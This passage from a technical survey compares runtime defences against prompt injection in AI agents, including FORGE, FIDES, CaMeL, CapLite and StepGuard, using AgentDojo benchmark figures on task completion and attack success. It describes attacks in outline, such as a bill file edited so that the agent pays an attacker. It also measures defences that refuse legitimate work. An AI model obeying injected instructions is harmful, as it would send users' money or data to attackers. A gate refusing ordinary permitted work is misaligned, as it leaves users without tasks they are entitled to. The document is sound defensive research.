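| Correct block ended the user's task | 13 | 3 |
| False block ended the user's task | 2 | 25 |

Both gates have a utility under attack of 50%, but they need different fixes. Gate A could save up to 13 tasks by letting the agent continue after a correct block, while Gate B needs a policy that blocks fewer legitimate actions. Benign utility helps distinguish them, because if false blocks are as common without an attack as during one, the agent completes about 78% of benign tasks with Gate A and 55% with Gate B.

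### One attacked run, scored under each response

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker has edited the file to include an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. The agent proposes the transfer before it has paid the bill, and the gate correctly flags it.

| Response | What happens next | Bill paid | Attacker paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The run ends | No | No |
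| Error return | The agent goes back to the bill | Yes | No |
| Error return | The agent gives up or keeps proposing the transfer | No | No |
| Substitution | The gate saves the transfer as a draft, and the agent pays the bill | Yes | No |
| Escalation | A human refuses the transfer, and the agent pays the bill | Yes | No |
| Escalation | A human approves the transfer, and the agent pays the bill | Yes | Yes |
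| Escalation | Nobody answers | No | No |

Halting the agent prevents the theft but scores zero for utility under attack, the same score as a gate that wrongly blocks the bill payment. Returning an error can prevent the theft and still let the agent pay the bill.

The wording of the attack affects a halting policy's score. AgentDojo's "Important message" attack tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, so a policy that halts the run at the attacker's first action usually does so before the user's task is finished. If the message told the agent to finish the user's task first, the same policy could halt the run after that task was done.

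### Two policies in the same gate

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo. Both policies are tested with the same agent, GPT-4o, and the same gate, which returns an error when it rejects an action.

The first policy comes from FIDES, the information-flow system described earlier. Once the agent has read untrusted data, this policy refuses nearly all consequential actions. The second, a provenance policy, checks where the details of each action came from. If the user names the recipient of an email, this second policy still lets the agent send it after reading an untrusted file.

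Sometimes the user describes a target without naming it, as in a request to delete the largest file. The provenance policy then identifies the largest file from the list the agent retrieved and allows only that deletion. An agent could exploit this by deleting the file, listing the folder again and deleting the new largest file. The policy therefore refuses a deletion if a different file is the largest in any list the agent has seen.

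The researchers also tested a tool filter, which fixes the available tools at the start, and an agent with no runtime defense. They ran each setup with and without a prompting defense that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool outputs. Each of the eight configurations ran 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked cases five times, for 5,230 runs per configuration. The paper gives mean runtimes for the four configurations that repeat the request.

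| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% | |
| Tool filter | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% | |
| Information-flow policy | 32.2% | 31.0% | 1.5% | |
| Provenance policy | 57.3% | 49.4% | 1.7% | |
| Repeated request alone | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Repeated request and tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
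| Repeated request and information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| Repeated request and provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

When the request is repeated, the provenance policy preserves 29 percentage points more benign work than the information-flow policy and stops about as many attacks. Most of the remaining attack successes are a scoring artifact from one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even when the gate blocks them all. Without those cases, the attack success rates in the last two rows fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. In all the other successful attacks, the agent recommends the attacker's hotel in its final reply, which FORGE doesn't check.

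The comparison covers only the FIDES policy, because the agent is AgentDojo's standard one. The full FIDES system also hides untrusted data from the agent. This let the agent finish more tasks without approvals in experiments by Kolluri and colleagues, so the full system would probably do better than the 33.2% here.

The number of refusals explains most of the gap between the policies. The next table covers the configurations that repeat the request.

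| Policy and type of run | Runs | Runs with a refusal | Completed despite a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow, benign | 485 | 287 (59%) | 10 (3%) |
| Information flow, attacked | 4,745 | 2,745 (58%) | 172 (6%) |
| Provenance, benign | 485 | 151 (31%) | 36 (24%) |
| Provenance, attacked | 4,745 | 1,575 (33%) | 525 (33%) |

Agents recovered far less often than with the same gate on τ²-bench, where about 80% of blocked runs succeeded. The τ²-bench agents were newer models, and many of their blocked calls were mistakes they could correct. Here the information-flow policy leaves almost no permitted way to continue once the agent has read untrusted data.

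If FORGE had halted each run at its first refusal instead of returning an error, the provenance policy could have lost up to another 7 points of benign utility and 11 points of utility under attack. The information-flow policy would have lost at most another 2 and 4 points, respectively. In this experiment, the choice of policy therefore mattered much more than the choice between halting and returning an error.

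Most of the refusals in attacked runs were probably unrelated to the attack. The provenance policy refused at least one action in 33% of attacked runs and 31% of benign ones, and without a policy the attacker succeeded in only 14.1% of runs. The higher recovery rate under attack makes sense because blocking an attacker's action doesn't interfere with the user's task if the agent continues.

Adding the provenance policy to the repeated request raised the mean runtime by 30% but the median by only about 6%, so a minority of runs must have taken much longer. The information-flow policy raised the mean by 72%. The researchers did not record what the runs cost.

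### The baseline for a combined defense

Repeating the request raises benign utility from 79.0% to 83.7% even without a policy, perhaps because it keeps the agent's attention on the original instructions. An operator who can repeat the request needs to know what the policy adds, so the fair baseline is the repeated request alone, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* argues. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes the apparent effect of the provenance policy with repeated requests.

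| Baseline | Change in benign utility | Change in utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request alone | −21.2 points | −8.7 points |
| No defense | −16.5 points | +6.9 points |

Using the agent with no defense as the baseline understates the benign loss by 4.7 points, or more than a fifth. It also makes a loss under attack look like a gain, because the measured difference includes an improvement that came from the prompt, not the policy.

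In the configurations without repeated requests, adding the provenance policy lowers benign utility by 21.7 points and utility under attack by 7.5. These losses are close to those in the first row, so agents lose about the same amount of work to the policy with or without repeated requests.

### How an attack can appear to help

With the request repeated, both FORGE policies have slightly higher utility under attack than without one. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for CaMeL, a defense that turns the request into a program. CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks without an attack and 27.2% under attack. This doesn't mean that attacks help the agent.

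The two rates weight the same tasks differently. In AgentDojo's original version, each task counts once in the benign runs. In the attacked runs, it counts once for each attacker goal, so a banking task counts nine times and a Slack task counts five times.

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases | Share of benign runs | Share of attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 | 41% | 38% |
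| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 22% | 17% |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 21% | 22% |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 16% | 23% |

Suppose an agent completes 20 of the office tasks, 7 of the Slack tasks, 12 of the travel tasks and 12 of the banking tasks, and attacks have no effect on it. Its benign utility is 51 out of 97, or 52.6%. Under attack, it completes 120 office cases, 35 Slack cases, 84 travel cases and 108 banking cases, which is 347 out of 629, or 55.2%. Utility under attack is 2.6 points higher only because the agent is good at banking tasks, which make up a larger share of the attack cases than of the benign tasks.

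FORGE's experiments used a later version with 949 attacked cases, so the weights there are different. The gaps of about one point in its results are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Researchers can remove the weighting effect by averaging the attacked runs of each user task first. If task $t$ has $m_t$ attacked runs, of which the agent completes $c_t$, the adjusted rate over $N$ user tasks is

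$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{c_t}{m_t}.$$

In the example, this gives 52.6%, the same as the benign utility.

### CaMeL and the systems that followed

CaMeL (2025) influenced many later designs. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. An attacker's email can affect the values the plan uses but can't add a step.

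Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, and it stopped nearly every attack but completed few tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a benign utility of 30.0% with GPT-4o mini and no successful attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version, which completed 29 of 97 benign tasks and 195 of 629 tasks under attack, and again no attack succeeded. Xu and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 20 of 13,935 runs, but benign utility averaged 24.9%, compared with 59.4% without a defense.

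Xu and colleagues found that CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defense. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more favorable. It calls the loss of utility "comparatively modest" and says the loss should shrink as models get better at writing code. Bad code does cause part of the loss in the reruns. With one small model, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of runs. In Google's Gemma 4 family, that share fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, but the failure rate showed no clear trend with capability across all 15 models.

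Better programming can't remove all of the loss, because the policy checks also reject legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compared CaMeL with its checks on and off, and found that turning them on stopped every attack but completion collapsed. CaMeL's fixed program also limits completion, and prevented it from completing any AgentDyn task.

Later systems give the agent more freedom to respond to what it reads. FIDES lets the agent read a hidden value but then limits its later actions more tightly. FORGE's provenance policy removes some of those limits by checking the details of each action separately. SecureClaw keeps the usual cycle in which the agent proposes one tool call at a time. In its own tests, it completed 59 benign tasks and 356 tasks under attack, about twice as many as CaMeL, but a few attacks succeeded.

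CapLite instead uses a plan that is simpler and takes less compute to check. Before reading any data, the model lists every change it intends to make. Ordinary code then allows a change only if the user's request states its recipient, amount or other target. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. But it completed 28.1% of benign tasks, mostly because small models planned badly.

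CapLite escalates to the user when a necessary detail appears only in a tool's output. Xu and colleagues tested it without a user to answer, so they counted each of these escalations as a failure. The escalations account for 8% to 12% of the failures, so answers from a user could have raised completion by at most six to nine points.

### A learned gate

Unlike FORGE, which needs someone to write its rules, *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to judge each tool call before it runs. The training examples include pairs of runs that are identical up to a risky step, where one agent takes the dangerous action and the other avoids it. If the model judges a call unsafe, the agent receives an error return with feedback to reconsider, but not the model's reasons.

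The table shows results with a Qwen model as the agent. For AgentHarm, where the harmful requests come from the user, the last column gives a score for how far the agent carried them out.

| Benchmark | Benign tasks, no gate | Benign tasks, StepGuard | Attack success or harm, no gate and StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 90.7% | 25.1% and 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 66.7% | 21.2% and 9.3% |
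| AgentHarm | 70.9% | 52.8% | 22.8 and 3.4 |

The average utility loss of 2.8 points in the paper's summary covers only the first two benchmarks. On AgentHarm, the agent lost 18 points of benign work. The checks added only about 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, or 7% of the running time.

Zheng and colleagues don't report utility under attack, so their results don't show how often the agent returned to the user's task after a correct block. Their analysis of StepGuard's mistakes suggests that an agent could ignore an injected instruction and still have its next legitimate action blocked. In about a quarter of 307 false alarms on recorded actions, the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely.

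An early version of StepGuard was much better at recognizing unsafe actions than safe ones. The researchers then gave more weight in training to whichever group the model judged less accurately. This raised benign utility on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, compared with the same training without the adjustment, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

### When attacks are rare

Utility under attack describes a world in which every run is attacked. Most deployed agents probably spend nearly all their time on ordinary work. If a share $\pi$ of runs is attacked, the overall completion rate is

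$$(1-\pi)\times\text{benign utility}+\pi\times\text{utility under attack}.$$

Assume that one run in 1,000 is attacked. With repeated requests and FORGE's provenance policy, the agent completes

$$0.999\times62.5\%+0.001\times63.8\%=62.5013\%.$$

This equals the benign utility to two decimal places. The next table shows the same calculation for all four configurations with repeated requests. The last column leaves out attacks that the gate blocked but AgentDojo counted as successful.

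| Added to the repeated request | Completion if every run is attacked | Completion if 1 in 1,000 is attacked | Successful attacks per million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5% | 83.7% | 141 |
| Tool filter | 69.5% | 73.4% | 31 |
| Information-flow policy | 34.4% | 33.2% | 3 |
| Provenance policy | 63.8% | 62.5% | 2 |

In a million runs, the provenance policy prevents 139 successful attacks and loses about 212,000 tasks, or about 1,500 tasks for each attack prevented. If every run were attacked, the figure would be 0.6. The policy could still be worthwhile if an attack might empty a company's bank account, but not if the worst outcome is an unwanted calendar entry.

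The tool filter loses about 940 tasks for each attack it prevents. Replacing the filter with the provenance policy prevents another 29 attacks and loses another 109,000 tasks, or about 3,800 tasks for each additional attack prevented. For an operator who already uses the filter, the relevant comparison is therefore between the policy and the filter rather than between the policy and no defense.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the actual rate depends on the deployment. An agent that answers email from strangers will meet more attacks than one that reads only an internal database. Attackers can also adapt to the defense. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that repeating the request is unlikely to withstand an attack designed to defeat it, such as an instruction to ignore later messages. If such an attack always succeeded against the repeated request alone but did no better against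 the provenance policy, the policy would lose about 210 tasks, rather than 1,500, for each attack it prevented.

Measurements of benign work are scarcer in some related fields. *The Price of Safety* (2026) finds that researchers studying defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent has stored for later use, seldom measure the full loss of work these defenses cause on ordinary traffic. When attacks are rare, almost all of the lost work comes from ordinary traffic.

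The adjustment to StepGuard's training looks much better when attacks are rare. If the AgentDojo results held in deployment, the adjustment would add about 54,000 completed benign tasks and three successful attacks over a million runs, 1,000 of them attacked. StepGuard's utility under attack is unreported, but it could change the overall completion rate in this example by at most a tenth of a percentage point.
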